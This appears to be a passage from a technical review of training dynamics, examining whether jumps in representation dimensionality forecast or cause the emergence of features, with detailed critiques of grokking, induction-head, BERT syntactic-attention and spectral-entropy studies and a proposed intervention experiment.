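A probability of 0.034 is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but a researcher who has tried three measures on each of four layers has had 12 chances to find such a result. If the 12 tests were independent, the probability that at least one would reach 15 matches by chance is $1-(1-0.034)^{12}$, or about 0.34. To keep the overall risk of a false positive below 0.05, each test needs a threshold of about 0.004, which means at least 18 matches.

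The count also includes onsets that came before the jump, which are useless for forecasting. The windows after the jumps cover 20 per cent of training, so chance alone would give 5 matches on average. If only 7 of the 15 matched onsets came after the jump, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is 0.22. Even if all 15 came after, the forecast would have missed 10 onsets, and at least 25 of the 40 jumps would have been false alarms.

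#### Clustered onsets

The calculation also assumes that onsets are independent, but features often form together. If the 25 features appear in five tight groups of five, each group falls entirely inside or entirely outside a window. Fifteen matches then mean that three of the five groups fell near a jump. The probability of three or more groups doing so by chance is 0.32, about nine times the probability of fifteen or more matches with independent onsets.

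Chance matches also become more common if jumps and onsets both tend to happen early in training. Suppose 20 of the jumps and 20 of the onsets fall in the first 5,000 steps. The windows then cover 80 per cent of that period and about 27 per cent of the rest, so chance gives about 17 matches. Fifteen matches would be slightly fewer than expected by chance, even though the total numbers of jumps and onsets are unchanged.

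A better benchmark shifts all the real onsets by the same random number of steps, wrapping any that pass the end of training around to the beginning. This preserves the spacing between onsets, except in any group split at the end of the run, but breaks their alignment with the jumps. The researcher repeats the shift many times and finds how often it produces at least 15 matches. To account for testing 12 combinations of layer and measure, they can record the highest of the 12 counts at each shift and compare the highest real count with those. Shifts that differ by only a few steps give almost the same result, and a run of 20,000 steps allows only about 100 shifts that differ by a full window, so this test cannot establish a probability much below 0.01.

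Shifting also moves early onsets into the later part of training, where jumps may be rare, which can make the real alignment look unusually close. With several seeds, comparing the jumps in one run with the onsets in another is safer, because both runs have the same learning-rate schedule and the same tendency to learn most things early. If jumps match the onsets of their own run no better than those of other runs, the dimensionality curve provides no information specific to that run.

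### The local learning coefficient

Several other signals compete with dimensionality as early warnings. The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which different weights can compute the same function. It describes how the region of similarly good weights around a solution shrinks as the standard becomes stricter. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's, then for small $\varepsilon$, ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

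$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the region extends from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. A loss of $w^4$ has a flatter minimum and a $\lambda$ of ¼. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to a sixteenth shrinks the first region to a quarter of its width but the second only to half.

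Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of small transformers. A two-layer language model with three million parameters went through five stages. It first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then learned longer sequences and began to use position. Heads that record the previous token began to form in the third stage, the induction circuit was complete by the end of the fourth, and the model converged in the fifth. The boundaries between stages coincided with turning points and plateaus in the coefficient, and many were not visible in the loss. A transformer with 50,000 parameters, trained to perform linear regression on examples in its input, also went through five stages.

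These stages are closer to interpretable features than a rise in accuracy is, because some of them correspond to components with a known function. But the direction in which the coefficient changes does not reliably indicate that new structure is forming. The coefficient usually rose as the language model acquired structure, but it fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and the researchers could not explain why. The theory also assumes that the gradient is zero, which is rarely true at a checkpoint in the middle of training.

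The researchers located the boundaries on complete curves and then worked out what the model had learned in each stage, so they did not forecast anything on unseen runs. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. They describe a refined version that measures the weights of one attention head at a time. Heads of the same type followed similar curves, and researchers used the method to find a previously unknown circuit for common combinations of tokens. It could help to show when individual components form, but it takes a lot of computation and has been used only on toy models.

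### Warnings from losses and gradients

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer record the losses on a fixed set of inputs over a sliding window of training steps and calculate the covariance matrix of those losses. When a network starts to learn something that affects many inputs, the losses on those inputs should begin to rise and fall together, so one eigenvalue of the matrix grows much larger than the others. Hennick and Corlouer use the variance of the eigenvalues as their warning signal.

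If ten losses fluctuate independently with variance 1, all ten eigenvalues are 1 and the signal is 0. If the losses move together perfectly, one eigenvalue is 10, the others are 0 and the signal is 9. The participation ratio of the same matrix falls from 10 to 1. Here it counts independent patterns in the losses, not directions in a representation. Doubling all the eigenvalues quadruples their variance but leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so larger fluctuations throughout the network could raise the warning signal without any new coordination.

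Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal on linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly outside that task. They knew when each transition happened and checked whether the signal spiked before it. As Howe points out, they did not report lead times, false-alarm rates or a comparison with simpler signals.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses gradients instead. The method takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, and compares the resulting weights with those from taking the steps in reverse order. The difference, divided by the sizes of the two steps, is the commutator defect. It is zero if the order does not matter and grows as the curvature of the loss makes each step affect the next.

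Xu trained transformers on two tasks. SCAN involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and the other task is to track the depth of nested brackets. The defect crossed its threshold before grokking in all 15 bracket runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 such SCAN runs. The twelfth had no detectable warning. In SCAN, Xu fitted the lead time as

$$\text{lead time} = 0.149\,t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18},$$

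where $t_{\text{grok}}$ is the step at which the network groks.

The formula fits the runs closely, but it takes the grokking step as its input, and a forecaster needs to calculate that step from the warning. Working backwards with the published coefficients can give more than one answer. For example, a warning at step 2,000 is consistent with grokking at about step 8,000 or step 24,000. For runs that grok after about step 39,000, the formula places the warning before training began. The formula summarises the runs used to fit it, and Xu would need to predict new runs to show that it can forecast.

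The same study measured how far the path of the weights during training ran along a single direction. This concentration declined before grokking on the bracket task but after it on SCAN, so whether a geometric signal changes before or after grokking can depend on the task. Other work also tries to forecast grokking from a spectrum. For example, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) combines prediction with interventions.

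### The bifurcation theory of concept emergence

Yang's theory applies directly to representations. It attaches a probe that tries to describe the cloud of activations as $K$ round clusters, without influencing the network's training. All the clusters have the same variance, $1/\beta$, and the probe learns $\beta$. If every cluster centre sits at the middle of the cloud, the curvature of the probe's loss for moving the centres apart along a direction with variance $\lambda_i$ is

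$$\frac{\beta}{K}(1-\beta\lambda_i).$$

While this is positive, any small separation between the centres shrinks again. It first turns negative along the direction with the largest variance, $\lambda_1$, when $\beta$ exceeds

$$\beta_c=\frac{1}{\lambda_1}.$$

Beyond this point, called a bifurcation, the centres move apart. The ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ is therefore the cloud's largest variance, $\lambda_1$, divided by the variance of each cluster. If $\lambda_1$ is 4 and each cluster has variance 10, the ratio is 0.4 and the centres stay together. If the cluster variance falls to 2, the ratio is 2 and they separate. Yang defines a concept as emerging when the ratio crosses 1.

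The ratio does not measure dimensionality, because doubling every variance in a representation halves $\beta_c$ but leaves the stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank unchanged. The crossing can also occur in data without groups, because one long cloud meets the same condition.

Yang's grokking experiments show that the crossing alone can forecast little about grokking. The crossing came between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs, but the average grokking step ranged from 1,250 to 38,150 across four settings. The three runs without weight decay did not grok within 50,000 steps, so the crossing would have been a false alarm in all three.

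Yang argues that the ratio, combined with the known weight decay, predicts whether and roughly when a network will grok. The prediction seems to depend mostly on the weight decay. Grokking took an average of 8,900 steps with a weight decay of 1.0 and 147,167 with 0.1, while the timing of the crossing hardly changed. Yang fitted a power law to runs at six strengths of weight decay, with three seeds each, but did not test it on new runs. Even for the original runs, the power law predicts grokking at about 65,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.2, where the average was 88,000.

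In self-supervised image networks, which learn without labels, $\beta/\beta_c$ departed from its normal course about eight epochs before cluster quality did. Each condition had only one seed, and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing the results. One change to training lowered the final cluster accuracy from 55 to 25 per cent, and another raised it to 70 per cent. The ratio diverged early in both cases, and the size of the divergence did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

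Yang also forecast which features of a sparse autoencoder would become interpretable. Yang measured interpretability by part-of-speech purity, the share of a feature's 100 most strongly activating tokens that belong to the most common word class among them, such as nouns. A feature's purity after 1,000 of 20,000 steps had a rank correlation of 0.41 with its final purity, averaged over three seeds. The tenth of features with the highest purity at that point ended with an average purity of 0.82, and the tenth with the lowest ended with 0.47.

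This forecast uses early purity rather than $\beta/\beta_c$, and it predicts which features become interpretable, not when they appear. The autoencoder learned to describe activations from a language model that was already trained and did not change during the experiment, so the result provides little evidence about when a language model forms its own features.

### A forecast on unseen runs

Howe's forecasts of induction come closest to the full protocol. Howe used previous-token heads, which form the first part of the induction circuit, to predict when a transformer would be able to copy repeated sequences. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, ten because their data had no repetition and five because they had only one layer.

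A score for previous-token attention crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before copying emerged. The 30 runs crossed it in almost the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The best possible threshold on the loss predicted this order equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it detected a change already under way. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake.

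Howe used half of the 30 runs to calibrate a range about 300 steps wide for predicting when copying would emerge, and copying emerged within that range in all 15 of the other runs. All 30 runs learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would never have been off by more than 875 steps. The internal signal therefore improved on a forecast that was already fairly good.

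Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new runs. It was right for all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive data, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms in the six runs that could not learn induction. The study supplies some of the prospective evidence that Barez and colleagues found lacking, though only in small models and for one ability with a known precursor.

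The successful signal was a specific component of the circuit, not a change in dimensionality. In an earlier part of the study, on grokking, a spectral probe that needed no labels gave 34,200 steps of warning but then failed a preplanned confirmation test. It raised false alarms in new runs that could not generalise, and had largely been detecting changes Howe had made to the training.

Howe's transformers would suit a direct test of jumps. Researchers could record the participation ratio alongside the loss and the previous-token score, then check whether the ratio improves the forecast for unseen seeds. The runs without repetition would show whether dimensionality also jumps when no induction circuit forms.

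### Forecasting without a causal explanation

A forecast can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. A team that wants to save extra checkpoints before a feature appears only needs the jump to come early enough and often enough. Barez and colleagues describe a forecast by Snell and colleagues that does not require an explanation of the circuit involved. Snell's team fine-tuned small models on a task, observed how this shifted the point at which the ability emerged, and used that pattern to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

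An unexplained relationship may hold only for the training recipe that produced it. Howe found this in networks that grokked on MNIST. The overall size of the weights gave good warnings in ordinary runs, but the median warning time fell to zero when Howe altered training in ways that controlled their size. A forecast combining several signals, which had given a median warning of 10,400 steps without false alarms, also failed. The new recipe disrupted the measurements that had helped it avoid false alarms.

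The induction forecast had the same weakness. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability's emergence. Across 80 runs, the warning came about 84 per cent of the way to emergence, so Howe used a proportion instead of a fixed gap. The new rule was correct for all five runs at an unseen learning rate, but its predictions were much less precise. After a warning at step 5,000, it predicted emergence between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

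The rule failed more seriously when the data changed. Howe designed a language in which the previous token helped with ordinary predictions, so previous-token heads were useful even without induction. The original rule then raised a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn induction. When the rule also required an early sign of copying, it raised no false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the ten runs that could learn induction. Howe used knowledge of what the heads do to design both the language and the revised rule.

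A change in the learning-rate warm-up could break a forecast based on jumps in dimensionality, because the warm-up may set when the early collapse happens but not when features form. A team could recalibrate the forecast after each change to the training recipe without understanding the cause. That is practical for small networks, which researchers can train dozens of times, but a large language model may have only one full training run. Its forecast would have to be calibrated on smaller models, and the calibration may not transfer. In Howe's grokking experiments, thresholds tuned on modular arithmetic failed on MNIST, and vice versa.

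## Intervening during training to test cause

A jump in dimensionality can precede a feature in every run, and help to forecast it, without helping to produce it. Suppose the end of the learning-rate warm-up separately triggers a jump after 100 steps and a feature after 500. The jump always comes first, but preventing it would not delay the feature. More runs and closer checkpoints would only confirm the order. To find out whether the jump helps produce the feature, researchers have to change the jump and see what happens to the feature.

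Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, follow Judea Pearl in distinguishing three kinds of causal question: whether two things vary together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a particular outcome would have been different if something had been different in that case. Evidence that answers one of these questions does not answer the next. For example, a probe may predict from a layer's activations that a language model will refuse a request, but an earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the refusal. Similarly, matching the dates of jumps and features can show only that the two occur together.

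Researchers can continue training from the same checkpoint twice, using the same data in the same order but preventing the jump in only one run. The two runs then share their whole history up to that step, which isn't possible with most subjects of causal research.

### The limits of editing a finished network

Most causal experiments in interpretability edit a trained network and record how its output changes. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies this approach to dimensionality. Gaussian noise raised what the paper calls effective dimension in three image classifiers, and accuracy fell as dimension rose (pooled correlation −0.94). But in two of the networks, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points while effective dimension rose from under 10 to more than 220. Only the third network, where dimension rose the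 most, lost most of its accuracy, falling by 76 points. Noise can also harm accuracy directly. And because all three networks had already learned to classify the images, the experiment cannot show whether low dimension helped them learn.

Chen and colleagues explain that such edits can mislead because other parts of a network may adapt to a component during training, for instance by cancelling some of its output. Removing the component then disrupts those parts, even if the network could have learned the task without it.

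The opposite error is also possible, because a network may need something early in training that it no longer needs at the end. Selective neurons, which respond to only one class of input, once seemed a promising way to interpret networks. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount that Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons harm performance, and that Ranadive and colleagues later traced them to early training. According to Chen and colleagues, the later work found that networks need selectivity only briefly, near the start. Someone who removed selective neurons from a finished network could therefore wrongly conclude that they had never been useful. A short collapse in dimensionality might likewise matter when it happens but leave nothing to edit afterwards.

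### Four explanations and their predictions

If a jump and a feature occur close together, there are four basic explanations, and earlier results offer a possible example of each.

- **Enabling.** The change in dimensionality allows the feature to form. Ge and colleagues suggested something like this for Pythia, where the network may compress its initial features to make room for new ones.
- **By-product.** The feature produces the change. In modular addition, a working Fourier circuit makes memorised answers unnecessary, and weight decay can then remove them, which lowers the rank of the weights.
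- **Common cause.** Something else, such as the learning-rate schedule, produces both.
- **Same event.** The jump and the feature are one change described in two ways. In the three-mode linear network, the strength of a learned mode is also the variance of a direction in the hidden layer, so neither can change without the other.

The explanations predict different results when researchers intervene during training.

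| Explanation | Jump blocked | Feature blocked | Jump induced early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling | Feature forms late or never | Jump occurs on schedule | Feature forms early, if nothing else is missing |
| By-product | Feature forms on schedule | No jump | No change in the feature's timing |
| Common cause | Feature forms on schedule | Jump occurs on schedule | No change in the feature's timing |
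| Same event | Feature does not form | No jump | Feature appears with the jump |

If blocking the jump in dimensionality stops the feature from forming, the jump may have enabled the feature, or the two may be the same event. Blocking the feature in a separate set of runs would distinguish these explanations, because the jump should still occur if it enabled the feature, but not if the two are the same event.

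Real networks could give mixed results. A small fall in dimensionality might enable a feature, whose growth then makes the fall larger. In that case, blocking the feature would shrink the jump without removing it. An intervention can also accidentally affect a common cause of the jump and the feature. Lowering the learning rate might prevent a jump, but it would also slow everything else, so a delay in the feature would be little evidence that it depends on the jump.

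### Blocking syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues provide the most complete example of blocking an interpretable structure during training. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. They trained a 12-layer model with 768 units per layer from three random seeds, hiding 15 per cent of the tokens in text from books and English Wikipedia. Their analysis covers the first 300,000 steps because training sometimes became numerically unstable after that.

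The structure is syntactic attention, the tendency of particular attention heads to link words that are grammatically related. In "The tired dog chased a ball", for example, one head might link "tired" to "dog" and another "ball" to "chased". Chen and colleagues measured this by choosing the best head for each type of grammatical relation and calculating how often its strongest link from a word went to the correct word, using 1,000 newspaper documents with known grammar. Syntactic attention is a pattern of connections, so it is closer to part of a circuit than to a feature in the sense of a direction in the activations.

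They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time.

#### What happens in ordinary training

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of this drop and soon levelled off. Grammatical accuracy then rose sharply as the loss kept falling. The learning-rate warm-up had ended at step 10,000, so it is unlikely to have determined when these changes happened. Both rises remained abrupt when Chen and colleagues replaced the accuracy scores with continuous measures, such as the average attention between related words.

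Chen and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate intrinsic dimension from the activations of a summary token that BERT adds to each text. The dimension declined for most of training. It fell steeply just before syntactic attention appeared, rose until grammatical accuracy began to climb, and then resumed its decline. They interpret the steep fall as a sign that the network was adopting a simple strategy, and the rise as a burst of memorisation.

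This order fits several explanations. Dimensionality falls before syntactic attention appears, perhaps because compression enables it, and rises afterward, perhaps because the new structure lets the network represent more distinctions. A common cause could also produce the whole sequence.

#### The regulariser

To control syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that depends on how strongly related words attend to each other:

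$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \kappa\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j).$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting masked words, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on $x_i$. An automatic parser identified these words in the Wikipedia text. The score $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a word in $D(x_i)$ across all heads and layers, summed over both directions. A positive $\kappa$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it.

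If a sentence has three such pairs, with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the added term is $1.6\kappa$. The score uses the largest weight anywhere in the network, so moving a link to another head does not avoid the penalty.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammatical accuracy at step 100,000 | Grammatical accuracy at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
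| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

Suppressing syntactic attention prevented the sudden rise in grammatical accuracy, so this attention seems necessary for the normal rise. The models still performed above chance, which means they had learned some grammar or found cues that often give the same answers. Promoting syntactic attention did not clearly improve grammatical accuracy, and it made word prediction much worse.

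Comparing finished models would not have revealed this. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammatical accuracy across 25 separately trained BERT models. All the models had acquired syntactic attention to a similar degree, so comparing them could not show what happens without it.

#### Lifting the suppression

In other runs, Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention at first, then ended the suppression by setting $\kappa$ to zero. After brief suppression, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. Ending the suppression at step 3,000 gave the lowest loss at step 100,000. However, they chose that step because of its loss, and the advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. Longer suppression made syntactic attention appear later and more weakly, until there was no clear rise.

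The reason may be that the networks learned something else in the meantime. In the models with continuous suppression, the loss had a separate sharp drop at about step 6,000, when they became better at using distant words. Models whose suppression ended during this transition were worse on every measure than those released before or after it. Blocking an event can therefore both delay it and change the network in which it would later occur.

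Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected something closely related to syntactic attention. Grammatically related words often stand near each other, and the suppressed models attended less to nearby words in general. A run that penalised links between equally close but unrelated words would show whether losing local context alone harms grammar. Still, whenever they shifted the structure's onset, the rise in grammatical ability came after it, which is good evidence for a connection.

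#### The missing measurement

The study changed the structure and measured grammar but did not change dimensionality, so it cannot show whether the fall in intrinsic dimension helped syntactic attention to form. It could have tested how blocking the structure affects dimensionality, but its dimension curves, including those in the appendices, cover only ordinary training.

Running TwoNN on checkpoints from the suppressed models would fill this gap. If intrinsic dimension still fell just before the usual onset, the structure could not have caused the fall, leaving the enabling and common-cause explanations. If the fall disappeared, it would more likely be a by-product of the structure or part of the same event. The later rise needs a separate check because it could have a different cause.

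### Mixing representations to delay grokking

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* comes closer to manipulating dimensionality itself. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using 20 per cent of the sums and ten seeds. Every 200 steps, they measured the normalised spectral entropy, $\tilde H$, of the last representation before the output. $\tilde H$ is the logarithm of effective rank, divided by $\ln 128$ because the representation has 128 units. The average $\tilde H$ fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99 per cent, which corresponds to a fall in effective rank from about 44 to 19.

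#### The forecasts

The paper's critical threshold of 0.609, which it says entropy crosses before every run groks, is the average entropy at the grokking step. Individual values range from 0.584 to 0.654. The run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached the threshold, unless its entropy had earlier dipped below 0.609 and risen again. The reported average warning of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which detects a fall of more than 0.05 over five readings. It gave a warning in all ten runs on addition but in only five of ten runs on a task that combines permutations.

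To forecast the time left until grokking, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\Delta T = 245{,}000\,(\tilde H-0.609)^{1.65}.$$

The formula predicts about 5,500 more steps before grokking at an entropy of 0.709 and about 1,700 at 0.659. It accounts for 54 per cent of the variation in the remaining time, and the 95 per cent range for a single run is about 6,000 steps either way. The headline error, 4.1 per cent of the total time to grokking, is for forecasts made just before grokking, when simply forecasting that the network is about to grok would also be accurate. Entropy predicted the remaining time better than the size of the weights or training accuracy did, but the comparison did not include the number of steps already trained.

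#### The intervention

The researchers then tried to prevent the fall in entropy by mixing the representations of different examples during training. They replaced each representation $z_i$ in a batch with

$$\tilde z_i = 0.9z_i + 0.1z_{i+1},$$

where $z_{i+1}$ belongs to the next example, and the last example takes its share from the first. The training loss was the average of the loss on the original representations and the loss on the mixed ones.

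Mixing made grokking happen later. The researchers also ran a norm-controlled version, rescaling the weights during mixing so that their overall size followed its normal course.

| Training | Runs that grokked | Average grokking step | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 14,360 | |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 | 5,020 steps |
| Mixing with norm control | 28 of 30 | 22,664 | 8,304 steps |

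The first delay is weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.044 in a one-sided test, which counts only delays as evidence. A two-sided test would roughly double that value. The delay with norm control is much clearer (p = 0.00005), and its average excludes the two runs that had not grokked by step 50,000.

It is less clear that the fall in entropy explains the delay. The paper claims that mixing stops the representation from collapsing without otherwise changing the loss, but half of the new loss comes from contaminated representations. Mixing also has no direct effect on entropy. If neighbouring examples in a batch are unrelated, it multiplies the variance in every direction by $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, so each direction keeps the same share of the variance and $\tilde H$ stays the same. Any change in entropy must therefore come from what the network learns in response, and a network that has to answer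 correctly despite the contamination might learn more slowly for other reasons.

The mixing result also conflicts with the proposed threshold. According to the paper, mixing kept average entropy above 0.609, yet all ten networks grokked. Either some individual runs fell below the threshold, or grokking does not require crossing it.

The norm control makes it unlikely that a change in the size of the weights caused the whole delay. But rescaling the weights is itself an intervention, and the delay was longer with rescaling than without it. A group with rescaling but no mixing would show how much of the 8,304-step delay came from the rescaling.

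#### "Interventional" instead of "causal"

The researchers called their evidence "causal" in earlier versions of the paper but later changed the word to "interventional". They explain that mixing may have altered the flow of gradients, the optimiser's running estimates of gradient size, or the behaviour of the attention layer. Any of these effects could have delayed grokking, and the researchers did not measure them. In their view, a fully causal claim would require randomly assigning different entropy levels while controlling everything else that affects training. However, one of the paper's propositions still describes the fall in entropy as the "primary causal driver" of generalisation.

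The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that this kind of mixing delays grokking in this transformer. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating results this way, in terms of the intervention performed.

#### Entropy and Fourier features

In five further runs, the researchers measured features directly. For each of the ten largest directions in the representation, they found the best-matching wave over the possible answers, then averaged the correlations. This average, the Fourier alignment, rose from 0.12 in the untrained network to 0.62 at grokking. Before grokking, its correlation with entropy was −0.82 on average.

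The researchers conclude that entropy and alignment summarise the same underlying change. This same-event explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the fall in entropy drives generalisation, at least if generalisation means forming the Fourier features. The correlation alone doesn't establish the explanation either, since both quantities drift steadily before grokking. Both measures also depend on the same spectrum, so they aren't independent. If a Fourier feature moved from the eleventh largest direction to the tenth, alignment could rise even though the feature was already there.

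These runs had no mixing. Measuring Fourier features in the mixed runs would show whether mixing delayed the features or only the later rise in accuracy.

Dimensionality can collapse without Fourier features forming. In a simpler network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but Fourier alignment stayed near zero and the network had not generalised after 80,000 steps. The paper suggests that such networks lack the right architecture for the task, but others without attention have grokked modular addition. These include Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network and those in *How to Tame Grokking*, which took about 362,000 steps on average. The network that had not generalised may have needed different settings or more time.

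### Forcing dimensionality down

*How to Tame Grokking* describes the reverse experiment, which induces a collapse. Its regulariser, GeomDR, penalises all the variance outside the largest $d^*$ directions of each hidden layer:

$$R = \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{j>d^*}\lambda_j.$$

For a layer with variances of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a target of two directions, the penalty is 3. In the main experiments on networks without attention, the penalty began at step 2,000, after the networks had started to fit the training data. It rose to full strength over the next 333 steps.

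Grokking modular addition took about 7,000 steps with the best settings, roughly 1/52 of the usual time. The participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer also fell to half its initial value at 3,000 to 5,000 steps instead of 15,000 to 25,000. The results were qualitatively similar on two other tasks and in transformers.

The enabling explanation predicts this for an induced jump, but other details fit it less well. In ordinary runs, the participation ratio had halved by step 25,000, but grokking did not occur until step 250,000 at the earliest. With GeomDR, grokking followed the fall within a few thousand steps. Halving the participation ratio is therefore not enough to bring on grokking quickly, and the penalty must do something more.

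The results for different targets also suggest that lower dimensionality was not what allowed the network to generalise. Targets of 16 to 64 directions all accelerated grokking strongly, and 64 gave the best average. Targets of eight or fewer made it slower and less predictable. In a closer comparison of four targets, the layers settled at different participation ratios, but accuracy followed a broadly similar course. If lower dimensionality were the cause, these differences should have affected the timing more.

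One possible reason is that GeomDR also penalises large activations, so a network can reduce the penalty partly by shrinking them. Halving every activation in the example above would cut the penalty from 3 to 0.75 but leave the participation ratio at 3.2. Other research has linked the size of the weights to the timing of grokking, so scale could cause both the collapse and the early generalisation. A penalty on total variance, adjusted to shrink the activations by the same amount, would test this.

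Starting the penalty at steps 2,000 to 4,000 worked best, while starting at step 500 or 1,000 gave slower and more variable results. The paper suggests that early compression disrupts useful representations before they have formed. If so, some features, or parts of them, must exist before the collapse can help.

#### Other constraints on rank

Constraints on weights have given different results. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of the weights from the start of training, which did not speed up grokking. DeMoss and colleagues induced grokking by penalizing the spectral entropy of the weights, according to the spectral-entropy paper. Timing may explain the difference, since a fixed limit restricts the network before it has learned anything, whereas a penalty lets it use many directions at first and fewer later. Neither experiment imposed a particular dimensionality on the activations.

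Researchers can also induce a feature instead of a jump. Chen and colleagues mention an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer architecture to resemble an induction circuit, to test whether forming induction heads caused an early transition in training. Measuring dimensionality in such a model would test the by-product explanation, which predicts that the jump should come earlier if the circuit does.

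The main training-time experiments each leave out part of what is needed to connect dimensionality with features.

| Experiment | Direct target | Main outcome | Measurement that would complete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Attention between related words | Grammatical accuracy | Intrinsic dimension under suppression |
| Spectral entropy | Mixing of representations | Test accuracy | Fourier features under mixing |
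| GeomDR | Variance outside the largest directions | Test accuracy | Onset of Fourier features under the penalty |

### A decisive experiment

A small transformer trained on modular addition would be a good place to start, because its features are known and researchers can train it many times. Researchers would first train ordinary networks with closely spaced checkpoints to find when the participation ratio of the activations jumps. They would then resume training from a checkpoint shortly before the jump under several conditions.

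To block the jump, they could add a penalty of the form

$$\kappa(\ln D-\ln D_0)^2,$$

where $D$ is the participation ratio of the activations and $D_0$ is its value at the chosen checkpoint. The penalty is zero if the ratio stays where it was and grows if it moves in either direction. Unlike the GeomDR penalty, it does not reward the network for shrinking all its activations. Moving $D_0$ up or down early in training would induce a jump with the same method.

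The network might keep the participation ratio constant by adding variance in directions it does not use, while the Fourier features form as usual. This would show that the features can form without a change in it. Researchers would still have to check whether effective rank or intrinsic dimension had jumped instead.

#### Separating the jump from side effects

A sham perturbation would test whether any disturbance of the same size delays the Fourier features. At each step, the researchers could calculate how far the penalty would move the weights, then move them the same distance in a random direction that leaves the participation ratio almost unchanged. If the sham delays the features as much as the real penalty does, the delay is not evidence that dimensionality affects when they emerge.

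The experiment needs two control groups to account for the size of the weights. One would combine the block with rescaling, so that weight size follows its normal course, and the other would have the rescaling alone. Of these two groups, the spectral-entropy study lacks only the second.

Learning speed is harder to match, because a penalty that competes with the task will usually slow training. One solution is to compare networks at the same training loss as well as at the same step. Another is to also train each network on an unrelated task and record when it learns a feature that normally forms well before or after the jump. If the penalty delays the Fourier features by 5,000 steps and the unrelated feature by 4,800, it has mostly slowed learning in general.

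#### Doses and release

Researchers could block a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of the jump. If the jump enables the features, larger blocks should generally delay them longer, though there could also be a threshold, with no delay until the block is nearly complete. Each block must produce the intended participation ratio, which researchers can confirm from the activations. If the delay depends on the strength of the penalty but not on the participation ratio, that would suggest a side effect, as the results with GeomDR do.

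Other runs would remove the block partway through training. If the jump enables the features, it should occur once the block is gone, and the features should follow after about the usual interval. If the features form while the block is still in place, they did not need the jump. If they never form, the result is ambiguous, because the network may have settled on another solution in the meantime, as BERT apparently did. The runs should therefore remove the block at several different times, including some after only a short block.

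#### Measuring and blocking the features

The main outcome should be the onset of the features, with accuracy recorded separately. Otherwise, a block that delays the removal of memorised answers could appear to delay the Fourier circuit. The feature test must also work equally well in both groups. Fourier alignment would be a poor choice because it uses only the ten largest directions, and the block changes the spectrum. Probes for the sine and cosine of the answer's angle, trained separately at each checkpoint, would not depend on which directions are largest. The researchers would fix the list of frequencies and the accuracy threshold before comparing the groups, and use the restricted loss to check that the network relies on the features.

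Further runs could block the features without directly constraining dimensionality. They would penalise the network whenever its activations vary with the answer along any of the Fourier waves, much as Chen and colleagues penalised syntactic attention. These runs need their own sham control, such as an equal penalty on random patterns over the answers, because removing any group of directions can change the spectrum. If the jump disappeared under the Fourier penalty but still occurred under the sham, it would depend on the features.

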